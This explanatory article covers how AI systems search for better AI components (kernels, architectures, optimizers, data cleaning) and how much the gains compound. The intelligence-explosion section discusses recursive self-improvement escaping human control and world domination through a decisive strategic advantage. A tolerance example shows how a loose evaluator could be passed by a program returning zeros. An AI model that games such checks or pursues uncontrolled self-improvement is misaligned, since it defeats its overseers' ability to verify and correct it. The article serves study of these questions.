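# AI-Assisted Design of AI Components and Its Strategic Consequences

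## What does it mean for AI to help design the parts of AI systems?

AI-assisted design of AI components is the use of AI systems to find better parts for AI systems. The part may be a network architecture, a training algorithm, a piece of low-level code or the layout of a chip. People choose the goal, the test and the limits. A program then proposes designs, tests them and keeps the better ones. For instance, engineers at the chip maker NVIDIA ran a coding agent for a week on a routine that language models execute constantly. The agent produced a version somewhat faster than the versions that specialists had spent months tuning by hand.

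The practice matters beyond engineering because a better part can make a better or cheaper AI system, which may then help find the next part. Experts disagree about how far this loop can go. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop that Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers see the start of a potentially runaway feedback loop, while others see something closer to the switch from paper to spreadsheets.

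### The components

At the core of a chatbot is a neural network, a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs are good. A component is a separable part of such a system or of the process that makes it, and the main ones are these:

- The architecture fixes which calculations the network performs and in what order. Leading language models use an architecture named the Transformer.
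- The optimizer is the rule that adjusts the weights during training.
- The training data are the text, code, images and other examples from which the network learns.
- The reward is the score that the network learns to raise when it trains by trial and error (reinforcement learning).
- Low-level code carries out the network's arithmetic on the chip. Engineers call a routine of this kind a kernel.
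- The chip layout is the arrangement of circuits on the processor that runs the code.
- Agent software surrounds a trained model with instructions, tools, memory and stopping rules, so that it can pursue a task over many steps. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, call this layer the harness.

A component search is an automated search for a better component under goals and limits that people have set. It is one form of AI R&D automation, the use of AI to do AI research and development tasks that people used to do. AI R&D automation also includes tasks that don't involve a component search, such as repairing a broken training script.

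### The research cycle

Work on any component cycles through idea, implementation, experiment, interpretation and adoption. Toner and colleagues divide this work between two jobs. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and ration computing power. Research engineers write code, monitor the runs and fix bugs.

AI has moved furthest into the engineers' half of the work, implementation and experiment. Anthropic gives each new Claude model the same task. Claude receives the training code for a small AI model and has to cut its running time as far as it can. The faster code must pass every test of correctness that the original passed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher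 would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. These figures come from the company's own test, which favours a machine because the goal and the measure of success are set in advance.

The evidence that AI can supply research ideas is more mixed. In another project, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, and left them to propose and test their own hypotheses. Progress was measured as the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% over 800 cumulative hours. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to models of production size. AI can thus supply ideas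 for solving a given problem, but people still decide which problems are worth the effort.

It is less clear how well AI can interpret results and decide what to do next. Anthropic selected 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken an unproductive detour, showed Claude the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, rated the suggestion from the best model of April 2026 above the human's choice in 64% of cases. The comparison favors the model because Anthropic picked moments when the human had chosen badly and used a Claude model as the judge. Anthropic lists judging which results to trust and recognizing when an approach is a dead end as remaining human strengths.

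People also still make most decisions about adoption, meaning whether to put a change into a model or a product. Anthropic has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code before it is merged. But in nearly all the work Chen, Wang and Qu surveyed, an automatic signal scores the improvement while people audit the outcome and control deployment.

The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* regarded hypotheses and planning as vital, but their descriptions suggest that these take relatively little of a project's time. AI could therefore do much of the labour in a project while people still direct it. This also means that AI's success at coding is weak evidence of how well it could do the work left to people. As of January 2026, Toner and colleagues knew of no benchmark for generating research ideas or setting a research strategy.

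### The specification

Before a component search can start, people have to write a specification with five parts: the goal, the space of allowed designs, the evaluator, the budget and the adoption rule. *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail a search at NVIDIA that has all five.

Its target was attention, the central operation of the Transformer. A language model handles text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, attention works out how relevant the other tokens are and blends their information in proportion. In symbols,

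O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V.

The matrices Q, K and V hold three lists of numbers for every token (its query, key and value), d is the length of the query and key lists, and softmax turns raw relevance scores into positive weights that add up to one. For N tokens, the product QKᵀ is a table of N × N entries. At 32,768 tokens that is more than a billion numbers, and a plain program writes all of them to memory and reads them back. FlashAttention, a method that Tri Dao and colleagues published in 2022, works through the table in small tiles and keeps running totals, so it never stores the full table. *AutoKernel* (2026) reports that this made attention two to four times as fast. FlashAttention changed the order of the work but kept the same formula. This makes attention a convenient subject for an automated search, which can check each new version against a known right answer and time how fast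 it runs.

NVIDIA wanted to increase the throughput of attention, meaning the arithmetic done per second, on its B200 graphics processor. The existing implementations it had to beat were strong, since FlashAttention-4 and NVIDIA's own cuDNN library had each taken months of manual work on that generation of chips.

The allowed designs were programs in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for its processors, with embedded fragments of the chip's lower-level instructions. The agent could rearrange the work on the chip in any way that CUDA permits, but it could not change the chip or the formula. It could also read programming guides, the chip's specifications and the source code of FlashAttention-4, so it began with a good deal of expert knowledge.

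An evaluator is the program or procedure that scores a candidate design. NVIDIA's evaluator first compared a candidate's output with that of a reference implementation. If the output was wrong, the candidate scored zero. Otherwise, its score was its throughput, measured separately in several test settings. These settings differed in text length and in whether a token could draw on later tokens as well as earlier ones.

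"Right" needs a definition of its own, because computers round their numbers and two correct programs can differ in the last digits. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (2026), which presents another fast attention routine, accepts an output a against a reference value b when

|a − b| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01 |b|.

For a reference value of 2, this tolerance allows an error of 0.03. For a reference value of 0.005, it allows an error of about 0.01, so a program that always returned zero would pass. For routines whose outputs are naturally small, *ForgeKernel* (2026) scales the tolerance to the output and also checks that the output, taken as a vector, points in nearly the same direction as the reference.

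The evaluator only approximates the goal. NVIDIA wanted fast attention in general, but it scored the candidates at four text lengths, each with a single batch size. The approximation worked well in this case. When Chen, Ye and colleagues later tested the finished routine on 80 combinations of length, batch size and mask, most of which the search had never scored, it beat cuDNN on 68 and FlashAttention-4 on 74.

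The budget was seven days without human intervention. In that time the agent explored more than 500 directions and saved 40 versions.

Under the adoption rule, the search saved a new version only if it passed the correctness checks and at least matched the best score so far. Whether to put the best version into a product is a separate decision, and the *AVO* paper reports benchmark results, not use in production. On those benchmarks, the routine was up to 3.5% faster than cuDNN and up to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4, but it had no clear advantage on some of the shorter texts.

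The specification left the method open. In one version, for example, the agent found that one group of processes on the chip was running out of fast storage while another had more than it needed, and it moved some of the excess to the first group. Nobody had told it to look there. Systems of this kind are called evolutionary coding agents. A language model proposes changes to code, an evaluator scores them, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round.

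### From better parts to an intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which an AI system produces a better successor that is in turn better at producing the next one, with little or no human work. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that the field had not reached it. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) uses the phrase more loosely, for any contribution AI makes to faster AI research. The search at NVIDIA would qualify under that definition but not under the stricter one, because after a week the agent had produced a faster attention routine but had not improved the model it ran on, Claude Opus 4.6. Chen, Wang and Qu base their distinction on the evaluator. In what they call bounded self-refinement, a system improves against a fixed external test, while in the open-ended kind it also changes the test or the machinery of improvement.

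The concern that such a process could escape human control dates from the 1960s. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. He added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

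In current use, an intelligence explosion is AI progress that keeps accelerating because each gain in AI speeds up the next. It need not begin with Good's single machine. Drexler (2019) argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* that automating many separate research tasks could cause one without an agent that rewrites itself.

Judging how close a component search comes to any of this requires comparing rates of progress. The speed-up is the rate of AI progress with AI help divided by the rate without it, or by an earlier rate if that one is unavailable. A 10% faster attention routine does not make AI progress 10% faster, because attention is one of many calculations and calculation is one of many inputs to progress. Similarly, Anthropic's contributors merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026), a researcher at the evaluation organisation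 METR, points out that this is not eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job.

Another input is experiment compute, the computing power that a developer uses to test research ideas, as distinct from final training runs and customer use. Testing attention routines takes little compute. When Chen, Ye and colleagues ran eight searches side by side for 32 hours, they used at most 256 processor-hours per routine. Testing a new architecture or optimizer takes more because it requires training a network. Toner and colleagues list compute among the bottlenecks that could hold back automated research, however quickly the agents write code.

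A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of a rival, either in calendar time (the rival will reach the same point six months later) or in capability (the leader's systems can do things today that the rival's cannot). A decisive strategic advantage is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a superiority large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. Many steps separate a slightly faster attention routine from that outcome, and any of them can fail.

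Good called the intelligence explosion unquestionable. Sixty years later there are working searches to examine, and three questions matter most. How does such a search work, and what can it find? Do its gains compound, so that each round makes the next one faster, or do they run out? If they compound, do the benefits go to the developer or state that automates the work first, or to everyone who follows?

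## How does an AI system search for a better component?

Every component search repeats the same loop:

1. Propose: a program generates a candidate design, usually by drawing on earlier ones.
2. Build: it turns the proposal into something that runs, for example by compiling a kernel or training a network.
3. Score: the evaluator tests the candidate and returns one or more numbers.
4. Select: a rule decides which candidates will shape the next proposals.
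5. Store: the design, its score and often the error logs go into a database.
6. Repeat until the budget runs out.

NVIDIA's attention search followed these steps, using a language model to propose candidates. Older methods proposed candidates without a language model, and their limits explain why the newer systems are designed as they are.

### Architecture search by reinforcement learning

A list of numbers can describe a simple neural network, so one network can write the description of another. Zoph and Le used this idea at Google to search for network designs in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (2016). Their "controller" was a small network that made one design choice at a time, each depending on the choices before it. It designed image classifiers made of convolutional layers, which slide small filters across a picture. For each layer, the controller picked a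 filter height and a filter width (1, 3, 5 or 7 each) and a number of filters (24, 36, 48 or 64). With 64 options per layer, a 15-layer network has about 10²⁷ possible designs. The controller also chose which layers to connect directly, which adds many more possible designs.

The search trained each proposed network for 50 passes through 45,000 small photographs and measured its accuracy on 5,000 others. The reward R was the best accuracy from the last five passes, cubed. Cubing widens the differences between good designs. For example, a rise in accuracy from 0.90 to 0.95 raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.86.

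Networks normally learn by gradient descent, which works out how a tiny change in each weight would alter the result and moves every weight in the helpful direction. This doesn't work directly for the controller, because its output is a set of discrete choices and the accuracy arrives only after a separate training run. Zoph and Le therefore used a policy gradient, which estimates the helpful direction from samples. Let θ be the controller's weights and P(a; θ) the probability that it produces architecture a. The goal is to raise the expected reward

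J(θ) = Σₐ P(a; θ) R(a).

Because ∇P = P ∇log P, the gradient is

∇J(θ) = Σₐ P(a; θ) R(a) ∇log P(a; θ).

This is an average over architectures that the controller itself produces, so a batch of m of them gives an estimate:

∇J(θ) ≈ (1/m) Σₖ Σₜ (Rₖ − b) ∇log P(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁; θ).

Here k runs over the architectures in the batch and t over the choices within each one. The baseline b is a moving average of earlier accuracies. Subtracting it makes the estimate much less noisy. It adds no bias, because probabilities sum to one and ∇log P therefore averages to zero. If b is 0.73, the update makes every choice in a network with a reward of 0.86 more likely, and every choice in a network with a reward of 0.60 less likely. Good and bad choices within a network get the same credit, so the controller needs many samples to tell them apart.

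The search trained 12,800 networks, 800 at a time, on 800 graphics processors. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of the field, puts the duration at two weeks, which comes to roughly 270,000 processor-hours. The best network the search found rivalled the top hand-designed networks of its day.

### Gradient-based search

Much of that computing went into training networks from scratch and then throwing them away. One remedy in the survey is weight sharing, where candidates reuse weights that others have already trained. DARTS, a method that Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang published in 2018, goes further and merges all the candidates into one network. At each position in the network, instead of choosing between, say, a small filter, a large filter and a direct connection, DARTS runs all three and blends their outputs:

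output(x) = Σₒ pₒ · o(x), with pₒ = exp(αₒ) / Σ exp(αₒ′).

Each operation o has an adjustable number αₒ, and the softmax formula turns these numbers into shares of the output. If there are three operations and all their numbers are 0, each operation supplies a third of the output. Raising one number to 2 increases that operation's share to 79%.

Because the shares vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them along with the network's weights w. The full problem has two levels:

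minimise L_val(w*(α), α) over α, where w*(α) minimises L_train(w, α) over w.

The best architecture is the one with the lowest error on held-out data after its weights have learned from the training data. Finding it exactly would require fully training a network for every small change in α, which sets the share of each candidate operation. DARTS instead alternates between one update to the weights and one update to α. When the search ends, it keeps the strongest operations and trains the resulting network from scratch.

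This saves a lot of computing, but the search never runs the final network. An operation that worked well as 40% of a blend may not be the best choice on its own. People also have to list every option in advance, and the processor's memory has to hold all of them at once. Many components can't be meaningfully blended. For example, combining half of one scheduling rule with half of another doesn't produce a program.

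### Evolution over programs

Evolutionary search keeps a population of candidates, changes some of them at random, and builds the next generation from the better ones. It works without gradients or a list of ready-made parts. *AutoML-Zero* (2020) used this method to search for entire learning algorithms, starting from empty programs.

*Unified Functional Hashing in Automatic Machine Learning* (2023) reused the setup and describes it in detail. Each candidate has three functions. In a working algorithm, one sets the starting values, one makes a prediction and one learns from the error. Each function is a list of elementary instructions that act on a small memory of single numbers, vectors and matrices. An instruction might add the numbers at addresses 0 and 5 and write the result to address 2. To score a candidate, the evaluator trains it on a small set of labelled examples and then measures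 its accuracy on others.

Evolutionary search has found small neural networks that learn by gradient descent, a method nobody had put into the instructions. But the search makes changes at random, and almost all of them break the program or do nothing. The approach therefore depends on tests small enough for a computer to run in enormous numbers.

### Evolutionary coding agents

A language model proposes far better changes than random mutation does, because it has learned from a huge amount of code and technical writing. FunSearch, which Google DeepMind presented in 2023, used such a model to propose changes to programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) compare it with its 2025 successor in *AlphaEvolve*. FunSearch evolved a single Python function of up to 10 to 20 lines, used millions of proposals and needed tests that took at most 20 minutes on one ordinary processor. AlphaEvolve evolves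 whole files of up to hundreds of lines, needs only thousands of proposals and can spend hours testing each one on many specialised chips. The longer tests are practical because better proposals mean that fewer have to be tested.

The user supplies an evaluation function and a starting program, and marks the blocks of code that the system may change. The starting program can be crude, as long as it runs. Each round then has four parts.

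AlphaEvolve first builds a prompt for a language model. It draws a parent program from its archive, along with several others as inspiration, and includes their code and scores. Users can add equations, papers or advice. The system can also vary the wording at random and have a model write extra instructions, which evolve in a separate database.

The model then generates edits to the code. In an illustrative example from the paper, the parent is an image classifier with 86.2% accuracy, and the prompt also contains an earlier version with 79.6%. The model's output includes a brief argument that the network is too small and too prone to memorising its training data, followed by edits that double the number of blocks from three to six and switch to an optimizer that also shrinks the weights. Each edit includes the exact lines it replaces, so an ordinary program can apply it. The original system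 used Gemini 2.0 Flash to generate a large volume of ideas and the slower Gemini 2.0 Pro to generate occasional better ones.

The evaluator then tests the new program in stages. Small, quick tests screen out faulty programs, so only promising candidates reach the tests that need more compute. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate a single candidate if many machines share the work. If the user wants a quality that is hard to compute, such as simplicity, a separate language-model call can grade it.

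Finally, the program and its results go into the archive. A search that always built on its top scorer would soon fill up with near-copies of one design, so the archive has to keep a variety of designs. AlphaEvolve's archive borrows from two older methods. MAP-Elites sorts programs into cells by features such as length or complexity and keeps the best program in each cell, so a short program can survive even when longer ones outscore it. Island models keep several populations apart and let them exchange programs only occasionally, so that one early success can't take over all of them.

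Novikov and colleagues tested which parts of AlphaEvolve matter by removing them one at a time from a search for faster ways to multiply matrices. Results got worse when the model always received the original program instead of evolved ones, when the prompt lacked background information, when the system used only a small language model, and when the search could change just one function. The changes behind AlphaEvolve's matrix-multiplication results took 15 successive mutations, which suggests why the archive is so useful. Few of those mutations would help much alone, and a model that restarted from the original program each time would have to find them all at once.

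### Searches that change their own strategy or keep lessons

AlphaEvolve's rules for choosing parents stay the same throughout a run. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *EvoX* that a rule that works well early in a search can work poorly later, so they have a language model rewrite it during the run. In EvoX, the strategy determines which parent to modify, which other programs to show as inspiration, and whether to ask for a small refinement, a redesign or an unrestricted change.

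An inner loop searches for solutions under the current strategy for W tests, normally a tenth of the budget. An outer loop then compares the best score at the start of that window with the best score at the end. If the rise falls below a threshold, a language model writes a new strategy. It works from the earlier strategies, how well each did, and a summary of the current population. The score for a strategy is

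J = (s_end − s_start) · log(1 + s_start) / √W.

The logarithm gives more weight to progress from a high starting score, where gains are harder to achieve. For example, a rise of 0.05 counts about 30% more from a score of 0.7 than from 0.5.

One of EvoX's tasks was to write a filter for a noisy signal. The filter had to be smooth, quick to react and faithful to the signal, with few false changes of trend. EvoX first picked parents at random and got stuck on simple moving averages. At test 20 it switched to refining the single best program, which didn't help. At test 40 it started pairing programs with complementary strengths, such as a smooth but slow filter with a fast one, which produced the largest jump in score of the run. Later it turned to bigger redesigns, and in the last ten tests to fine adjustments. Its final score was 34% higher than that of a search that chose at random throughout.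 Random choice is a weak baseline, but EvoX also outperformed four stronger fixed strategies on a geometry problem.

*ASI-Evolve* (Xu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) adds memory instead. Before a search starts, the system receives notes on what people already know. For a search over more efficient forms of attention, it received about 150 entries drawn from 100 papers. After each test, a language model reads the full logs and writes a short report on what happened and why. In later rounds, the system retrieves the notes and reports relevant to the current design.

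One test of both additions used a small puzzle, packing 26 circles into a square. The search started slowly but kept improving without the notes, whereas it started well and then stalled for long stretches without the reports. The notes also changed which selection rule worked best. A rule that favours high scorers, with a bonus for programs it has rarely used, matched the best known result in 17 rounds, while MAP-Elites needed 79. Deliberately keeping a variety of programs became less useful when good prior knowledge guided the search.

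The attention search shows how much these systems still rely on human research. Xu and colleagues traced 51.7% of all designs to the notes from the literature, 38.2% to the system's own experience and 10.1% to new ideas. Among the 105 designs that beat the baseline in a follow-up test, the share from experience rose to 44.8% and the share from new ideas fell to 6.6%.

### Why the cost of a test governs the search

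The less compute each test uses, the more tests a search can run on a fixed budget. Testing a new architecture or optimizer means training a model, and a full-size training run takes far too much compute to repeat a thousand times. Searches therefore rely on proxies, which are tests that use less compute and stand in for the full-size run.

The usual proxies for a full test are a smaller model, less data and a shorter run. Suppose a full test takes 100 hours and a small one takes 1. Fully testing 1,000 candidates would take 100,000 hours. Giving them all the small test and then fully testing only the best ten would take 2,000. Early stopping saves more time by ending a run as soon as it looks hopeless. ASI-Evolve, for instance, puts a time limit on each run, and before any training begins, a separate agent rejects designs that break basic rules.

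The attention search by Xu and colleagues tested designs in models of three sizes. It first tried new designs in models with about 20 million weights, trained on 1 billion tokens. It then tested promising designs at 340 million weights, and five finalists at 1.3 billion weights and 100 billion tokens. Training compute grows roughly with the number of weights times the number of tokens, so training one finalist took about 6,500 times as much compute as training one small model. By that estimate, training the five finalists took about twenty times as much compute as training all the small models in 1,773 rounds of search.

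The danger is that the proxy ranks the designs wrongly. Take two hypothetical designs whose errors after t thousand training steps are

A: 4 + 10/√t and B: 3 + 14/√t.

A short test can pick the wrong component because it favors fast early learning, while the user wants the best final result. After 4,000 steps, component A has an error of 9 and component B has an error of 10, so a short test picks A. Their errors are equal after 16,000 steps, but after 100,000 steps A is at 5.0 and B is at 4.4. Tests on small models can mislead in the same way if a change fixes a weakness that only small models have. In a staged search, the larger test will show that A was disappointing, but it won't show that B was better, because B was eliminated earlier.

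*ArchAgent* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026) used AlphaEvolve to search for a better rule for deciding which data to drop when a processor's fast memory is full. Scoring each rule was slow because a simulator had to imitate the processor step by step. A single standard simulation of a billion instructions could take over 12 hours, and some simulations of several processor cores took two to four days. The researchers therefore searched with shorter runs, such as 100 million instructions. Some gains from the short runs did not carry over to the long ones, so they checked the resulting rules again in longer runs.

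In the attention search, all five finalists still beat the human-designed baseline at the largest size, by 0.07 to 0.97 percentage points over 16 benchmarks. The smallest of these margins could easily be due to chance, which is a problem for a search even when the proxy is perfect.

### Selection under noise

Test scores for the same design vary by chance because each training run starts from different random weights and each benchmark contains only a sample of the possible questions. In the first stage of the attention search, each benchmark used 500 questions. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 500), or about 2.2 percentage points. Averaging ten such benchmarks reduces it to 0.7 points, about as large as the gains being measured. Giving every design the same questions cancels part of the error, but not the variation between training runs.

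A search makes this worse because it picks the highest score, which tends to belong to a design that was both good and lucky. Suppose a search tests 1,000 candidates once each. Their true gains g over the current design follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.5 points. Measurement adds an error e with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 point, so the measured gain is x = g + e.

The variances add up, so the observed gains have a standard deviation of √(0.5² + 1²) = √1.25 ≈ 1.12. The largest of 1,000 draws from a bell curve lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. The best observed gain is therefore about

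3.24 × 1.12 ≈ 3.6 points.

How much of it is real? True gains account for 0.25 of the total variance of 1.25, or one fifth. For bell curves, the expected true gain behind an observed gain x is exactly that fraction of it:

E[g | x] = (0.25 / 1.25) · x = 0.2x.

The winner's expected true gain is thus 0.2 × 3.6 ≈ 0.7 points, and the other 2.9 points are luck. The winner has about a 5% chance of being worse than the design it would replace. The candidate with the largest true gain, about 0.5 × 3.24 ≈ 1.6 points, is probably further down the list.

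Retesting the finalists gives a realistic estimate of the winner's gain, about 0.7 points on average. It also leads to a better choice, because the top ten candidates' true gains average about 0.6 points but differ from one another by about 0.45, and new measurements can show which candidates are really good.

| How the search chooses | Extra tests | Expected true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the top scorer | 0 | 0.7 |
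| Retest the top ten once each and take the best new score | 10 | 0.9 |
| Retest the top ten 25 times each and take the best new average | 250 | 1.2 |
| Know every true gain exactly | – | 1.6 |

Even in the third case, the winning average will be slightly too high, at about 1.35 points, because the search has again picked the largest of several noisy numbers. An unbiased figure requires one more test, whose result is not used to choose the winner. Zoph and Le followed this rule by computing the score on their test images only once, for the network that had already won on the validation images.

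The same arithmetic helps decide how to spend a budget. If m is the expected maximum in standard deviations, the winner's expected true gain is

m · σ_g² / √(σ_g² + σ_e²),

where σ_g is the spread of true gains and σ_e the spread of the errors. Testing 10,000 candidates once each raises m from 3.24 to 3.85 and the expected gain from 0.7 to just under 0.9. Testing the original 1,000 candidates four times each halves σ_e and brings the gain to about 1.1, with fewer than half as many tests. When measurements are this noisy, a faster supply of ideas adds less than a better test.

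## What have these searches found, and how much did it help?

Automated searches have improved almost every kind of component that researchers have tried them on. The reported gains range from under 1% to more than fifty-fold, and much of that variation comes from the choice of baseline. A search can beat an untuned program by a large multiple, but it usually beats a component that specialists have refined for years by only a few percent. The effect on a whole system is often smaller still. Google reports that its best-documented improvements save about 1% of computing power or training time, although Meta reports much larger gains for individual models.

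### Low-level code

Many of the results come from kernels, because a program can check and time them automatically. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Amazon that ran over a thousand agents at once on SOL-ExecBench, a public NVIDIA benchmark of 235 problems taken from real AI models. For each problem, the agents received a definition of the operation in PyTorch, a standard library for neural networks, but no reference kernel.

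In November 2026 the system's kernels ranked first on three of the benchmark's leaderboards. Across the 209 problems on those boards, they were on average 4.40 times as fast as an optimised PyTorch baseline. One kernel was more than 1,000 times as fast as its baseline, while 21 were less than 1.5 times as fast, and two of those were slower. The benchmark's own site did the timing, which makes these results stronger evidence than a developer's own measurements.

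The same kernels show a much larger speedup against a weaker baseline. On Amazon's own processors, they were 11.2 times as fast as code from PyTorch's automatic compiler, while the official speedup at the time was 4.47. The compiler's code took about 2.11 times as long as the official baseline, and Amazon's chips ran about 1.19 times as fast as the site's. These two factors explain the whole difference: 4.47 × 2.11 × 1.19 ≈ 11.2.

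The benchmark also estimates how much room for improvement is left. Let t_k be the kernel's time, t_b the baseline's time and t_min the shortest time that the hardware allows. The score is

S = (t_b − t_min) / [(t_k − t_min) + (t_b − t_min)].

A kernel that matches the baseline scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. Amazon's system averaged about 0.82 on two of the boards. A kernel with that score has removed 78% of the baseline's avoidable time on that chip, leaving 22% (0.18/0.82). The first 2% of candidates in the search supplied 81% of the total gain.

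Qu and colleagues have not yet measured the gain from their kernels in a running AI service. They expect it to be smaller there, because such services already use tuned kernels. It could be as small as the gain from NVIDIA's search, which produced an attention routine at most 3.5% faster than the company's tuned library.

Meta already uses automated kernel search in production, mainly for the models that choose which advertisements to show. The research paper *KernelEvolve* (2025) reports kernels 1.25 to 17 times as fast as their PyTorch versions. The 17-fold gain is for one normalisation step on Meta's own chip, the MTIA. Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a company blog post about the same system, gives results for whole models. One advertising model handled over 60% more work per second on NVIDIA processors, and another trained over 25% faster on MTIA chips. These figures are more informative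 than the 17-fold gain because they measure the whole model rather than one step.

For Meta, having a kernel at all can matter more than having a fast one. Its advertising models use over 200 operations to prepare data. If a new chip lacks a kernel for one of them, engineers may have to run that work on separate servers, which adds 10 to 20 milliseconds of network delay to a service that has to respond within 100 milliseconds. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write and tune a kernel for each type of hardware, while *KernelEvolve* reports that the automated process takes hours.

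### From a faster kernel to a shorter training run

A kernel takes up only part of a training run, so a large gain in the kernel can have a small effect on the total. Google's AlphaEvolve, for example, found a better way to split a large matrix multiplication into smaller pieces, which sped up one of Gemini's training kernels by 23%. Novikov and colleagues report that this cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The baseline was strong, because the kernel had previously used rules designed by experts, according to *Google's AlphaEvolve Uses LLMs and Evolutionary Code to Solve Complex Math*.

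To see how 23% becomes 1%, let p be the kernel's share of training time and s its new speed relative to the old one, here 1.23. If nothing else changes, and the kernel doesn't overlap with other work, the new training time as a fraction of the old one is

1 − p + p/s.

The saving is therefore p(1 − 1/s), or 0.187p.

| Kernel's share of training time | Cut in total training time |
|---|---|
| 5% | 0.9% |
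| 20% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 9.3% |
| 100% | 18.7% |

A 1% saving from a 23% speedup implies that the kernel took about 5.3% of Gemini's training time. (If "23% faster" means 23% less time, the share was about 4.3%.) Even an infinitely fast version of this kernel would have saved only 5.3%. A second 23% speedup would save about 0.8%, because the kernel now takes about 4.4% of a slightly shorter run. To shorten training substantially, a search would have to improve many kernels or find one that takes up much more of the run.

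AlphaEvolve also made one implementation of FlashAttention up to 32.5% faster. The effect on a model's total running time depends on the share spent on attention.

### Data-centre software

Google's other main result comes from the software that assigns jobs to machines in its data centres. A machine can run out of memory while many of its processors are idle, or the other way round. VentureBeat's *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code* explains that AlphaEvolve's new rule for assigning jobs targets this stranded capacity. Novikov and colleagues report that the rule recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources on average. Google had already used it for over a year when they announced the result in May 2025. The rule is short and readable, which made it easier for engineers to adopt and debug.

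A year later, Novikov and colleagues added results from Google's customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest models, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of molecular forces about four times as fast. These gains are far larger than Google's own 1%, but the announcement gives no details of the code the customers started with, and Google sells them access to AlphaEvolve.

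Searches can also improve the software that runs finished models. When demand for a chatbot changes, this software must decide how to redistribute work and processors. A careful plan uses the hardware better but takes longer to compute and put into effect. In an experiment in *AUTOPOIESIS* (Jiang, Yan and colleagues, 2026), the most thorough policy took 33% longer overall than the best possible one, and the one that planned fastest took 40% longer. The paper's system uses a language model to keep rewriting the policy as conditions change. In a research evaluation, not a commercial service, it performed on average 34% better than existing serving systems, and up to 53% better.

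### Architectures and training data

Better architectures could matter more than faster kernels, because they can change how much a model learns from the same data. They are also harder to test. In the attention search by Xu and colleagues, 105 of the 1,350 candidates beat the baseline, DeltaNet, a human design whose computation grows in proportion to the length of the text rather than with its square, as in standard attention. At the largest model size, the best candidate averaged 52.01% across the accuracy benchmarks, 0.97 points above DeltaNet. Mamba2, another human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34 points.

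Most of the winner's advantage came from tests that had guided the search. It beat DeltaNet by 1.52 points on those tests, but by only 0.25 points on the six benchmarks the researchers had held back. One of the other four finalists did slightly worse than DeltaNet on the held-back benchmarks. Oddly, Gated DeltaNet, which people designed to improve on DeltaNet, scored 0.58 points below it in the same comparison. The results have no error bars, so differences of this size could reflect chance or the details of the training setup as much as the quality of the design.

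The scores also don't measure running speed. The search did not write tuned kernels for its architectures, so a design that learns slightly more from each token could still take longer to train.

The same system had more success with training data. It wrote rules for cleaning scientific and technical text, for example by removing duplicates and leftover web code while keeping formulas. Xu and colleagues then trained models with 3 billion weights on the original data and on the cleaned data. The average score over 18 benchmarks rose from 40.17% with the original data to 44.13% with the cleaned data. Training on the best human-curated dataset gave 42.42%.

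Four of the 18 tests account for 88% of that average gain. All four are multiple-choice tests of general, everyday or medical knowledge, and the model trained on the original data scored close to random guessing on each. On MMLU, for instance, which has four options per question, it scored 27.5%, and cleaning the data raised this to 46.1%. The cleaned data may have taught the model more facts, or it may have helped it learn to answer questions in this format. Scores fell on six tests, by up to about 3 points.

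### Optimizers and training algorithms

Lion, an optimizer from 2023, has been around long enough for other researchers to test it. Xiangning Chen and colleagues at Google found it by evolving programs, starting from AdamW, the standard optimizer. Let g be the current gradient, m a running average of earlier gradients, w the weights, η the step size and λ the rate at which the weights shrink. Each step of Lion is

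c = β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

w ← w − η(sign(c) + λw)

m ← β₂m + (1 − β₂)g,

where β₁ and β₂ are fixed numbers just below 1. Lion uses only the sign of c, so, apart from the shrinkage, it moves every weight by the same amount. It also stores one running average per weight while AdamW stores two, which saves memory.

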